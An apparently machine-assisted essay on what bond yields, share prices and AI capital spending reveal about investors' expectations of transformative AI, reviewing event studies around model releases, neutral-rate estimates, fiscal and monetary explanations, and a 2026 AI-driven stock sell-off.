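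Investors could plausibly treat open and closed models differently. Any company can run an open model on its own computers, which could lead more companies to invest and raise demand for capital. Björkegren cites studies in which open models cost 70% to 90% less than equally capable closed ones, so their benefits may also spread more widely. If closed models enrich mainly their owners, people who fear for their wages might buy more bonds when a closed model is released.

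The opposite signs may also be partly a result of arithmetic. Björkegren measures each yield change against the average trend over the whole period. The 47 windows of 31 trading days add up to about 1,450 days in a period of roughly 700, so almost every day falls in a window around a closed or open release. If yields fall faster than the trend around closed releases, they must rise relative to it on the remaining days, most of which are near open releases. Arithmetic doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the simple median changes, which don't depend on the trend, show it too. But the fall and the rise aren't independent evidence, and the evidence for the rise is weaker. In several of Björkegren's checks, the rise is hard to distinguish from chance.

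### Few events in turbulent years

OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude on 14 March 2023, two trading days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Investors seeking safety bought Treasuries, and the 10-year yield fell by about 40 basis points in three days. One such event can't produce the whole result, because it adds only about 1.3 basis points to the average fall across 30 windows. Andrews and Farboodi drop each date in turn and get similar estimates. When they drop two or three dates, yields still fall around the faster releases, but for some combinations the result is no longer statistically significant.

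The end of 2023 may be a bigger problem. The 10-year yield fell from nearly 5% in October to under 4% by the end of December, as inflation cooled and investors began to expect interest rate cuts. Three of the 30 dates fall in that period: Grok 1 on 3 November, Claude 2.1 on 21 November and Gemini 1.0 on 6 December. If yields fell by an average of half a point in those three windows, the windows would contribute five basis points to the simple average, about half of the total. The permutation test partly accounts for this, because some random dates in 2023 also fall in this period. In the September 2025 version, the effect was larger in 2023 than in 2024, when it was no longer significant by the end of the window.

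The July 2026 version uses more data to address this objection. Yields fell around faster releases in each of three periods, although the numbers are small, with five faster releases up to the end of 2023, three in 2024 and nine in 2025. At longer maturities, Andrews and Farboodi still find the fall when they control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. They get similar results when they draw the comparison dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, Treasury auctions or big technology conferences.

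More data from 2025 helps less than one would expect from 16 dates, because the releases are close together and the windows of faster and slower releases cover many of the same days. With 30-day windows, the regression estimates 122 separate daily effects from about 800 trading days. The overlap makes it hard to tell which release moved yields, or whether something else did.

Choosing the release dates also requires judgement. Between September 2025 and July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi moved the release of Grok 1.5 from 28 March to 15 May 2024, and Gemini 2.0 from December 2024 to January 2025. For OpenAI's first reasoning model, they switched from the full version, released in December 2024, to a preview released three months earlier. Each choice is defensible, since companies often announce a model before most people can use it. But the two 15-day windows for Grok 1.5 don't overlap, so the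 measured change in yields now reflects entirely different news.

### Narrower windows

A window of a few days would exclude most of this other news. Kung, Lustig and Paron report in The Two Cents that the 10-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 6.6 basis points in a three-day window around 17 releases, and by 9.0 over fifteen days. If the yield typically moves six basis points a day, chance alone would move the three-day average by about 2.5 points and the fifteen-day average by about 5.6. By this rough standard, the three-day fall is much harder to explain by chance. Breakeven inflation and the term premium also fell. However, the post doesn't report a test of statistical significance, and one of the releases came in the week after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

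Other short windows give weaker results. In the September 2025 version, a window of five trading days on each side of a release gave p-values of 0.12 for the 10-year Treasury and 0.064 for the 30-year. With the same window, Björkegren finds a smaller gap between open and closed models than in the main results.

In September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi found that yields started to fall two to five trading days before a release, which fits with news leaking from people who test models early. In the July 2026 version of the paper, the fall starts 10 to 15 trading days before. It is less plausible that bond investors learn how good a model is two or three weeks in advance. Bettors on the prediction site Polymarket, who had money at stake, began to raise the odds of GPT-5's release only four days beforehand, although Björkegren notes that information about its likely quality had been leaking for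 months. A fall that starts so early could be due to a leak, a delayed response to the previous release, or something unrelated to AI.

The September 2025 version also contains a result that Andrews and Farboodi did not expect. If releases bring more news about AI than ordinary days do, yields should move further than usual around them, whether up or down. But the typical size of the move was ordinary, with p-values between 0.56 and 0.96 for Treasuries in 15-day windows, and only its direction was unusual. A real but small response to AI could produce this result, because thirty days of other news would hide the extra movement. Release dates that happened to coincide with falling yields could also produce it.

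The consistent direction is also odd because investors who learn from experience should be surprised upwards about as often as downwards. If yields reliably fell around releases, a fund could buy long-term bonds a few weeks before each expected model and sell them afterwards. A fall of ten basis points raises the price of a 30-year bond that makes a single payment by about 3%, a good return for a few weeks. Uncertain release dates make the trade harder, but 16 releases in one year give plenty of opportunities. The pattern has been public since July 2025, and investors who believed in it would have bought earlier and weakened it.

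Models released after the July 2026 version of the study will provide a better test than further checks on the older models, because Andrews and Farboodi chose their method before the new models came out. Researchers will still have to separate the effect of these releases from the effects of a war, a rise in the Federal Reserve's interest rate and heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies, all of which moved yields in the same year.

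## Separating AI from deficits, monetary policy and inflation

Several causes other than AI have pushed up long-term real yields in the US since 2022, and together they can explain most of the rise.

### The rival explanations

Government debt is the most obvious alternative explanation for higher interest rates. The federal deficit is about 6% of national income, and Christensen and Rudebusch note that official projections of the debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of national income between 2020 and 2025. If savers buy the extra bonds instead of lending to companies, capital becomes scarcer and earns more, which raises the neutral rate. The term premium rises if savers demand a higher return to hold more long-term bonds.

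Tighter monetary policy also raises real yields, but mostly at short maturities. If investors expect the Fed to keep its rate one percentage point higher for three years and then undo the increase, the 10-year yield rises by 0.3 points, the 30-year yield rises by 0.1 points, and forward rates for years 11 to 30 don't change.

The war with Iran cut the supply of oil and gas from late February 2026. An oil shock raises inflation for a year or two, so it should show up in breakeven inflation at short maturities. Two extra percentage points of inflation in one year add only 0.2 points to the ten-year average. Real yields could fall at first, because higher inflation lowers the Fed's policy rate in real terms.

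Central banks also stopped buying bonds. Max Kitson of Barclays told Robertson that the central banks' purchases had held yields down. Without them, private investors have to hold more long bonds, which has the same effect on the term premium as extra government borrowing.

The term premium is better understood as the combined effect of several causes than as a separate cause, though it is often listed as one. It can rise because investors have more debt to hold, because central banks have stopped buying bonds, or because the Fed has become harder to predict. In November 2026 Priya Misra of JPMorgan told Bloomberg that 10-year yields above 5% partly reflected a "risk premium due to uncertainty about the Fed".

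The causes also overlap in time. Fed Vice Chair Jefferson described the economy in October as facing a "cascade of shocks", including energy prices, the building of AI infrastructure and changes in trade policy, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Jefferson Says Higher Yields Signal Investors Are Reassessing Outlook* (2026). Economists have tried to separate such causes by estimating the neutral rate from daily bond prices, by adding up what happened on days with a particular kind of news, and by modeling saving and investment.

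### Estimating the neutral rate from daily prices

The forward yield on TIPS for years 6 to 10 is a natural starting point for estimating the neutral rate, since today's business cycle should be over by then. Economists use term-structure models to try to strip this yield of the term premium and the extra yield on bonds that are hard to sell.

Such a model assumes that a few underlying factors move yields at all maturities. It estimates from past data how these factors usually evolve, and uses this to forecast the short-term real rate for each future year. It also requires bond prices to be consistent across maturities, so that nobody could make a riskless profit by trading one bond against another. The premium is the forward yield minus the forecast rate.

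The split between expected rates and the premium depends heavily on how fast rates are assumed to return to normal. Suppose the short-term real rate is 3% today, its long-run average is 1%, and the forward yield for years 6 to 10 is 2.5%. If past gaps from the average halved every year, the model's forecast for those years is about 1.0%, and the premium is the remaining 1.5 points. If the gaps halved every five years, the forecast is about 1.7%, and the premium is only 0.8 points. TIPS have existed only since the late 1990s, which covers few complete cycles, so the data don't settle how fast rates return to normal.

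The four models that Christensen and Rudebusch use account for inflation in different ways. One combines ordinary Treasuries with TIPS. Another adds inflation data and surveys of forecasters. The other two use only TIPS prices, which avoids modeling inflation during the unusual years after the pandemic. In all four, the neutral rate rises by roughly a percentage point or more from its low in 2020 or 2021.

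Estimates from other methods are much closer on the rise than on the level. Surveys of professional forecasters show a fall of just over two percentage points before the pandemic and a rise of about one point since. Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed, commenting on Rachel (2025) in *What Next for r*?*, estimated a common trend in real rates from inflation and bond yields in 18 rich countries. The trend rose by 0.8 points between 2019 and 2024 (95% range 0.1 to 1.5), but the range for its 2024 level was much wider, from about −1.5% to above 2%.

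| Estimate of the neutral real rate | Area and date | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Del Negro | 18 rich countries, 2024 | 0.3% |
| Del Negro | United States, 2024 | 0.5% |
| Rachel | Advanced economies, 2025 | 0.6% |
| Laubach and Williams, as Del Negro reports it | United States, 2025 | about 1% |
| Market participants surveyed by the New York Fed | United States, October 2026 | about 1.4% |

The last figure is the surveyed long-run policy rate of about 3.4% minus the Fed's 2% inflation target. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Ata do Fed abre porta para alta acima de 0,25 ponto* (2026) reports the survey from the minutes of the Fed's October meeting, which attributed the latest increase to a higher real neutral rate. Market participants had therefore begun to treat part of the 2026 rise as lasting.

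### Adding up the days with news

Daily estimates show on which days the neutral rate rose. Christensen and Rudebusch borrowed a method from Sebastian Hillenbrand, who had found that nearly all of the long fall in American yields before 2021 happened in three-day windows around Fed meetings. For each kind of news, they added up the changes in the neutral rate from the day before each news date to the day after. If that kind of news had pushed up the neutral rate, the sum should account for much of the total rise.

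Choosing fiscal dates is difficult because budget news arrives in pieces. The One Big Beautiful Bill, the large tax law of 2025, went through 140 actions in Congress. Christensen and Rudebusch chose 52 dates between January 2020 and September 2025, including official cost estimates and political surprises such as the Georgia Senate runoff of January 2021. Their selection was broad, and they say that their result probably overstates the effect of fiscal news.

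Their 26 AI dates are the releases that Andrews and Farboodi used, up to September 2025, with one date corrected. All of them fall on or after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They considered Google's announcements of its LaMDA and PaLM models in 2021 and 2022, but few people outside AI research paid attention to either.

The table shows the change in each estimate from its lowest point to the end of September 2025, in basis points.

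| Model | All days | Fiscal windows | AI windows | Fed windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries and TIPS | 96 | 17 | −27 | −31 |
| Treasuries, TIPS and surveys | 147 | 34 | −35 | −39 |
| TIPS only | 123 | 18 | −26 | −16 |
| TIPS only, adjusted for how hard they are to sell | 100 | 21 | −23 | −6 |
| Average | 116 | 23 | −28 | −23 |

Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and neither AI releases nor Fed meetings account for any of it. On average, the days outside all the event windows added about 144 basis points, which is more than the whole increase. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

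Timing partly explains the result for AI. Most of the increase came between 2021 and 2023, and for much of that time there was no widely known AI product for investors to react to. Expectations of transformative AI therefore probably did not cause the early part of the rise.

The falls around AI releases are weaker evidence. Only one of the four estimates, from the TIPS-only model without the adjustment, is significant at the 5% level. The dates and bonds are also largely the same as in Andrews and Farboodi's study, so these estimates are a check on that result with shorter windows, not an independent finding. The forward TIPS yield for years 6 to 10 fell by about 63 basis points in total over the AI windows, two or three times as much as the neutral-rate estimates. The rest of the fall must come from smaller premiums or from the models' other adjustments. Part of it could therefore reflect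 investors wanting more safe assets when AI improves.

The fiscal estimate is imprecise too. Fiscal windows cover about a tenth of all trading days, so by chance alone they would contain about a tenth of the rise. Based on the published standard errors, the upper end of a rough 95% range for their contribution is a third of the rise in one model and about two thirds in another. Some windows also contain other large events. For example, the Senate deal on the Inflation Reduction Act became public in July 2022, just after the Fed raised its rate by three quarters of a point.

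The Fed windows have a different weakness, which is that they miss news about monetary policy that arrives between meetings. Investors often learn that rates will rise from an inflation report, weeks before the Fed meets. Yields then rise on the day of the report and don't move around the meeting, or even fall if the Fed raises rates slightly less than investors expected. So the last column shows that surprises at meetings didn't raise the neutral rate, but it doesn't show that monetary policy as a whole had no effect on yields.

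Hillenbrand attributes the pattern before 2021 to investors waiting for the Fed to interpret the economy. If so, they might react to news about deficits or AI at the next Fed meeting instead of on the day it comes out. Christensen and Rudebusch tested this possibility, and the falls around Fed meetings are evidence against it.

Companies' plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres could also raise the neutral rate, and investors learn about those plans from profit reports and bond sales. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that such news may spread gradually. A similar test using the dates on which the largest technology companies announced their spending plans would capture this investment channel better than one using model releases.

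The sample also ends before the 2026 rise in real yields. The 10-year real yield rose by about a percentage point in the year to late November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen*. That is about as much as the neutral-rate estimates had risen in total before then, and it happened while AI borrowing was growing much faster than before.

### How much deficits add to yields

The effect of deficits on interest rates is hard to measure, because a recession increases the deficit and lowers interest rates at the same time. In 2009 the economist Thomas Laubach avoided this problem by using official projections of the deficit several years ahead, when any current recession should be over. He found that when the projected deficit rose by 1% of national income, long-term real rates rose by about 25 basis points.

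More recent studies find much smaller effects. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a literature survey with estimates of 1 to 6 basis points for a lasting one-point increase in the deficit. Courtney Wiegand estimated 2.3 basis points for the 10-year Treasury yield, and Gomez-Cram, Kung and Lustig estimated 6.75. If investors came to expect deficits to be permanently two points larger, yields would rise by half a point on Laubach's estimate and by less than a twentieth of a point on Wiegand's.

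Christensen and Rudebusch estimate about 3 basis points per point of debt, dividing the total rise in the 10-year yield over the fiscal windows, 65 basis points, by the 20-point rise in projected debt. They say that this fits the newer studies. But they describe the earlier estimates as effects of the deficit, and a deficit that is one point larger for ten years adds roughly ten points to the debt. Their own figure would therefore be about 30 basis points per point of deficit, close to Laubach's. Either the newer studies measure something different from what Christensen and Rudebusch's description implies, or the estimates disagree by a factor of five or more.

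Much of the effect of deficits on interest rates probably appears in term premiums rather than in the neutral rate. A 2026 Federal Reserve study of the Georgia runoff found that extra debt raised term premiums more than the neutral rate. In Christensen and Rudebusch's data, the 10-year nominal yield rose 65 basis points over the windows around fiscal news, while estimates of the neutral rate rose only 6 to 31. Fiscal news could therefore explain a good deal of the rise in government borrowing costs even if it explains little of the rise in the neutral rate.

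### A model of saving and investment

Rachel takes a longer view and models the advanced economies as a single block. In this model, the neutral rate is the interest rate at which the wealth savers want to hold equals the total value of productive capital, claims on company profits and government debt. People who expect a longer retirement or slower income growth want to hold more wealth, which lowers the rate. More government borrowing or a greater need for machines raises it.

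In a published comment on the paper, Adrien Auclert compared its results with those of a similar US study he wrote with three colleagues. The table gives the contributions to the change in the neutral rate, in percentage points. The rows don't add up exactly to the totals.

| Cause | Rachel, advanced economies, 1970 to 2050 | Auclert and colleagues, United States, 1965 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower productivity growth | −2.15 | −1.03 |
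| Demographics | −2.75 | −1.10 |
| Inequality | not included | −0.92 |
| Foreign demand for safe assets | −0.25 | −0.72 |
| Extra return investors want on risky assets | −1.60 | +0.09 |
| Government debt | +1.45 | +0.44 |
| Higher company markups | +1.05 | +0.97 |
| Social security and taxes | +1.30 | +0.22 |
| Interactions between causes | −2.00 | none |
| **Total** | **−5.30** | **−2.47** |

Productivity growth has a large effect on the neutral rate in both columns, which is the main reason to expect AI to raise the rate. In Rachel's model, growth slows from 2.8% to 1.4% a year, and each lost point lowers the neutral rate by about 1.5 points. Auclert's number is smaller because the two models make different assumptions about who gains from growth. In Rachel's, faster growth makes everyone's income rise more steeply over their lifetime, so they save less. In Auclert's, each new generation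 starts on higher pay, but nobody's own income grows any faster. A rapid AI boom would change the incomes of people already working, so Rachel's assumption seems the better guide to it.

The model estimates a neutral rate of 0.6% in 2025, though Rachel thinks a range of 0 to 1.2% better describes what it can establish. Without new influences, the rate drifts down towards zero. Ten-year real yields across the advanced economies were about 2% when Rachel was writing. They had fallen below the model's neutral rate before the pandemic, and Rachel interprets perhaps half of their later jump as a correction, which leaves less to be explained by AI or anything else.

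In Rachel's AI scenario, productivity grows 0.75 points a year faster for a decade and 0.25 points faster after that. Company markups rise by two points, and the labour share falls by up to 1.1 points. The neutral rate rises by just over a percentage point over several years. Of Rachel's five other scenarios, only a lasting fear of inflation has as large an effect. It makes government bonds less attractive as a safe asset and adds about a point almost at once. More military spending adds very little. The neutral rate returns to 3% or more only if all six scenarios happen together or some are stronger than Rachel assumes.

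AI could therefore account for the entire one-point rise in the neutral rate even if no one expects growth above about 3% a year. This seriously weakens the rise as evidence of transformative AI, because a modest productivity boom that investors are sure of can have the same effect on yields as a small chance of an enormous one.

Del Negro objects that AI looks like a poor explanation for the higher neutral rate, because the rate rose suddenly after the pandemic but rises slowly in Rachel's AI scenario. This objection is strong for estimates of the current neutral rate but weaker for bond yields. If investors learned today that the rate would be a point higher in five years, forward yields for that period would rise today. Christensen and Rudebusch estimate the rate five to ten years ahead, so their estimates should also have jumped on such news. The stronger argument against the AI explanation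 is that most of the rise came too early.

Del Negro's preferred explanation is a fall in the extra price investors pay for government bonds because they are safe and easy to sell. In the comment on Rachel's paper, this fall explains a third to a half of the rise between 2019 and 2024, though the estimate is imprecise. In a later paper, Del Negro and two colleagues find that it explains little. Some global cause still seems likely, because neutral rates have moved almost together across rich countries since about 1990. American budget news does not easily explain a rise that also happened in Europe and Canada. AI would affect every country, but so would a retreat from globalisation or the cost of moving to low-carbon energy.

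### Matching the causes to the 2026 data

Each cause should affect several prices at once, so a table of predictions helps narrow down what happened in 2026. The predictions follow from the mechanisms described so far and assume that nothing else changes. A corporate spread is the extra yield on a company's bonds over Treasuries of the same maturity.

| Cause | TIPS yields | Breakeven inflation | Forward real rates, years 11 to 30 | Share prices | Corporate spreads |
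|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors expect an AI growth boom | up | little change | up | either way | narrower |
| Investors fear extinction | up | little change | up | down | little change |
| AI companies borrow to build | up, more at short maturities | little change, or up | up slightly | up | wider for AI borrowers |
| More government debt, or no central-bank buying | up | little change, unless lenders fear inflation | up | down | narrower |
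| Tighter monetary policy | up at short maturities | down | little change | down | wider |
| Oil shock | down at short maturities | up at short maturities | little change | down | wider |
| **What happened in 2026** | **10-year up about a point in the year to November** | **10-year steady, near 2.2% in November** | **up about a third of a point from July to December** | **records in August, AI shares down in the autumn** | **narrow in September, under pressure in November** |

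In spring 2026, the oil shock was the main influence on yields only at short maturities. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for April, staff used a model to break down the rise in yields since the war began. According to the model, higher expected inflation had pushed up the two-year yield, and a lower expected real rate had offset part of the increase. For the 10-year yield, expected inflation had risen much less, and risk premiums had increased. Traders also expected the oil price to fall considerably within months.

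By the summer the pattern looked more like tighter monetary policy. Federal Reserve minutes for July record a rise of 25 to 30 basis points in Treasury yields, all of it from real rates, while shares fell slightly and long-term inflation compensation was unchanged. Similarly, in November, after a report of high inflation, the 10-year real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% in four trading days while breakeven inflation stayed between 2.20% and 2.24%, according to Federal Reserve data in *US-Anleihen*. Bloomberg reported that traders raised their expectations for further rate rises by September 2027 from about half a point to more than 0.8 points.

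Monetary policy can't easily explain the rise in distant forward rates. In July the 10-year TIPS yielded about 2.44% and the 30-year 2.91%, which implies an average real rate of 3.15% for years 11 to 30. By 3 December the implied rate was 3.50%. This rise of about 0.35 points could be off by several hundredths of a point because the July yields come from different days. Over the same months the 10-year yield rose by about half a point. If whatever raised the distant rates raised nearer ones equally, it accounts for about 70% of that rise, and expected Fed tightening accounts for the rest.

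Government debt, a larger term premium for other reasons, and AI could each explain that lasting part. Stable inflation expectations count against the idea that lenders expect the government to inflate its debt away. *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that breakeven inflation was 2.15% at November's auction of 10-year TIPS, the lowest at such an auction since January 2021. According to the site Tipswatch, this is unrealistically low, given that inflation averaged about 3.4% over the past decade. If investors expect more than 2.15% inflation, part of the TIPS yield is probably compensation for holding a bond that is hard to sell, and the true real rate is lower than the yield.

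Share prices and corporate spreads fit the AI explanations better than the debt explanation alone. Shares hit records in August while real yields were near their highest in many years. *Most Fed officials see need for another rate hike* (News, 2026) reports that officials at the Fed's September meeting still pointed to large stock market gains and narrow corporate spreads as signs that money was easy to raise. More government debt should narrow spreads but gives no reason for shares to rise. Extinction fears fit the evidence badly because they would lower share prices. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan argued that AI investment explains why shares and yields rose together, and cited the Institute of International Finance and Barclays, which both expect AI to raise the neutral rate.

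The autumn is harder to interpret. When technology shares fell after the October peak in yields, Treasury yields fell too. It happened again in late November, when the 10-year yield dropped from about 5.14% to 4.9% while shares and corporate bonds were under pressure, according to *US-Staatsanleihen*. Fading hopes for AI could explain these drops if those hopes had been holding yields up, but so could investors buying Treasuries for safety, as they tend to do when they are nervous about any kind of shares.

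Yields in other countries provide a partial check. Real yields in Britain and Germany were also near their highest in more than a decade in August. Al Cattermole of Mirabaud Asset Management told Robertson that in Europe, defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more than AI spending. This is consistent with a worldwide shortage of savings in which AI investment is one large source of borrowing among several.

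The rows of the table also overlap, because AI investment adds to inflation and so to expected rate rises. In October, Fed officials listed the strength of demand for AI investment among the things they wanted to see before deciding on another rate rise. Some of what looks like tighter monetary policy is therefore an effect of current company spending on AI, not of beliefs about 2045.

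## What stock prices and AI investment reveal

Unlike buying a Treasury, buying AI shares or building data centres is a direct bet on AI. But it is harder to infer expectations for the whole economy from these bets, because a company can profit from AI while economic growth barely changes.

### Why faster growth need not raise share prices

If a share's dividends grow at a steady rate $g$ for ever and investors discount them at a rate $r$, the share is worth

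$$P = \frac{D}{r-g},$$

where $D$ is the current yearly dividend. Faster growth raises $g$ and, by the Ramsey rule, $r$ as well. If investors want an extra return π (pi) for the risk of holding shares, then $r = \rho + \gamma g + \pi$, and

$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{\rho + \pi + (\gamma-1)g}.$$

With γ at 1, growth drops out. Suppose impatience is 1% and the extra return is 3%. At 2% growth, investors discount dividends at 6%, and the share costs 25 times its dividend. If they come to expect 10% growth for ever, they discount at 14%, and the share still costs 25 times its dividend. With other values of γ, the same good news can push the price either way:

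| γ | Price as a multiple of the dividend, 2% growth | 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 67 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 17 | 11 |

Wachter and Wachter get the same result from their fuller model, in which a claim on all future consumption costs 49.5 times a year's consumption whether investors expect no AI boom or an enormous one.

Share prices respond much more to who receives the income. If AI permanently doubled the share of national income that goes to shareholders, the price in the example would double at any growth rate. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would instead lower the price from 25 times the annual dividend to 20 times. These effects could partly cancel out, which may be why Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia around model releases.

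### AI shares as insurance

A high share price can also reflect fear, because AI shares can offset some of what investors would lose in an AI breakthrough. Chen models a household that lives partly on wages and worries about a sudden breakthrough, which the paper calls a singularity. Total consumption jumps by 50%, but the household's share halves, so its spending falls by a quarter. The gains go to owners of private stakes in AI companies, which the household can't buy. It can buy listed AI shares, whose portion of all dividends rises from 15% to 32% after the breakthrough.

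The dividends of AI shares therefore rise about 3.2-fold in the breakthrough, while those of other shares rise by only 20%. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to a household after it loses a quarter of its spending. Because AI shares pay out most when the household most needs money, it will pay a lot for them. The table gives Chen's results.

| Yearly chance of a breakthrough | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares, price as a multiple of the dividend | Other shares |
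|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction risk lowers the price of AI shares because insurance is useless to people who don't survive.

Investors accept a lower average return on AI shares for the same reason that people buy insurance they expect to lose money on. With a 1% yearly chance of a breakthrough and no extinction risk, Chen's numbers imply an average return of about 7.3% a year on AI shares and 9.9% on other shares. In years without a breakthrough, AI shares return only 5.8%. High prices for AI shares would therefore be a sign that the market expects them to return less than other shares, not more.

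The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The same numbers imply a safe real interest rate of about 10%, roughly three times the actual yield on long-term TIPS, and a price for other shares of about 13 times their dividends, when the S&P 500 traded at about 94 times in May 2026. Chen compares the results with the technology-heavy NASDAQ index, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that part of the difference comes from faster profit growth. AI agents wrote most of the paper. In the preface, Chen points out an error in a later result about whether households would block AI development, but the error doesn't affect the share prices.

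### What AI spending implies about growth

Companies put their own money at risk when they build data centres, so their spending may be better evidence of AI's expected impact than their share prices. Wachter and Wachter start from the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts put it at $755 billion for 2026, or 2.4% of US output, compared with the 1.5% that telecommunications investment reached in the late 1990s. The estimate for 2027 is $1,090 billion.

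They then ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify this spending. In their model, if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor $x$, companies want $x$ times as much capital. They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so spending of $155 billion in 2022 just maintained a stock of $620 billion. Call that stock $K_0$ and the yearly loss $d$. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 should then be

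$$I = K_0\,(d + x - 1 + 3dx).$$

Companies replace a quarter of the old stock, enlarge the whole stock by a factor of $x$, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. If this spending totals $2,452 billion, $x$ is about 2.7.

Jessica Wachter stressed in an interview with The Capitol Forum that the figure of 2.7 applies to a small part of the economy. The AI sector produced about 3% of output before the boom. The effect on total output depends on whether similar jumps follow. The model allows for one in 2029 and another in 2030, each with a 50% chance.

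| Further jumps | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Extra output by 2030 | Extra growth per year, 2024 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | 2.6 points |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | 6.8 points |

Only the first row comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chance because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty, citing the wide spread of AI forecasts. The investment boom therefore supports an extra 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, a useful but ordinary gain. Even the most optimistic row shows growth far below 30%.

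They estimate long-run growth of roughly 7% a year from share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06%. Adding an assumed extra return of 5% to the 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7% gives a discount rate of about 8%, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year to justify the price. In their model, this corresponds to about a 4% chance each year of another jump. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 5%. If investors required an extra return of only 3%, dividends would need to grow by 4.6% a year. Companies also return cash by buying back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total dividends. If buybacks shrank the number of shares by 1.5% a year, total dividends would need to grow by only about 5% a year.

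The calculation also holds the discount rate fixed while expected growth changes, which conflicts with the paper's model of interest rates. In that model, the discount rate rises with growth and the price of a claim on all consumption stays at 49.5 times a year's consumption, so the chance of another jump can't be inferred from that price. The 7% is therefore much less reliable than the 2.7.

The 2.7 also has weaknesses, since three quarters of the spending behind it was still a forecast when they wrote. But Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which is roughly on course for the $180 billion they assumed for the year. If spending in 2027 matched that of 2026, $x$ would be 2.4, and if it fell to the 2025 level, $x$ would be 2.0.

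Managers may also be wrong, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. Companies in a race may each build enough to win, though they can't all win. To address this, the paper estimates $x$ separately for each company, as though that company expected to be the only survivor, and gets values from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This doesn't really answer the objection, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers would also want much more capital, even if AI were no more productive than before. The estimates could instead be too low if managers are cautious, or if companies hold back investment to protect a monopoly.

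Spending by AI companies could still be a better guide to moderate booms than bond yields are. With risk aversion at 3, the model's safe real rate is 3.6% without AI, 3.8% if no further jumps arrive in 2029 or 2030, and 4.2% if two do. Economists disagree by more than this 0.6-point range about what the rate would be without AI.

### Which companies gained after ChatGPT

Comparing companies with one another avoids part of the discount-rate problem, because a change that affects all shares equally cancels out. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) uses this approach to study the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

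They had an OpenAI model judge 19,265 work tasks from a database of occupations. A task counted as exposed if tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. Using employees' public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, they estimated how much of each listed company's work consisted of exposed tasks. They then compared the stocks of the most exposed fifth of companies with those of the least exposed fifth.

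The most exposed companies outperformed less exposed ones by about 0.4% a day for two weeks, and by more than 9% by the end of March 2023. In the current version of the paper by Eisfeldt and colleagues, the two-week gap is 5%. Companies in publishing, information and computing gained, while finance and transport lost ground overall. More exposed companies still did better than less exposed ones within finance, but they did worse in property and leasing, perhaps because investors expected newcomers to replace them.

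Investors could have expected exposed companies to gain either because AI would make their staff more productive or because it would replace those staff. According to the current version, later data on hiring and profits support the second explanation. If so, some of the gain to shareholders came from lower expected wages, the kind of shift that Maresca's workers fear and Chen's household insures against.

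The comparison can show which companies investors expected to win, but not how much they expected the whole economy to grow. A gain of 5% for one group relative to another could come from a tiny increase in total output or a very large one. Exposed companies also tended to have high share prices relative to their assets, and such shares are usually more sensitive to interest rates, so the discount rate may not cancel out completely. Almost no company had used ChatGPT for anything important in December 2022, so investors were guessing at its value from what it might do. In a talk published by the Atlanta Fed (2026), one of the co-authors therefore separates exposure, actual adoption and economic value.

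### A sell-off caused by a work of fiction

Investors' view of exposed companies had changed by early 2026. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold companies that AI might harm, and the software company AppLovin lost almost 20% despite reporting better profits than analysts expected, according to Fortune (2026). Ten days later Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published an essay with the investor Alap Shah called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The essay is written as a memo from June 2028, when AI agents have replaced many office workers. Those workers spend less, so companies earn less and replace still more workers. The S&P 500 falls 38% in this scenario, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*.

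The essay was presented as a scenario, not a prediction. The next trading day, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell 1.7%, with losses concentrated in the sectors the essay described. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reported these losses and also mentioned uncertainty about tariffs. IBM fell 13%, and the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9% (Small, *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, 2026). Retailers, drug companies and Apple held up, according to TheStreet Pro.

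Investors in this episode were mostly changing their minds about which companies would lose from AI, since a higher discount rate would have hurt Apple and the drug companies too. IBM had ranked first for exposure to AI among the largest American companies in the 2023 study by Eisfeldt and colleagues. Investors bought exposed companies in December 2022 because AI might cut those companies' costs, but they sold IBM in February 2026 because AI might take its customers. Both reactions fit a belief that AI is powerful, so a fall in a company's share price doesn't show that investors have lost faith in AI.

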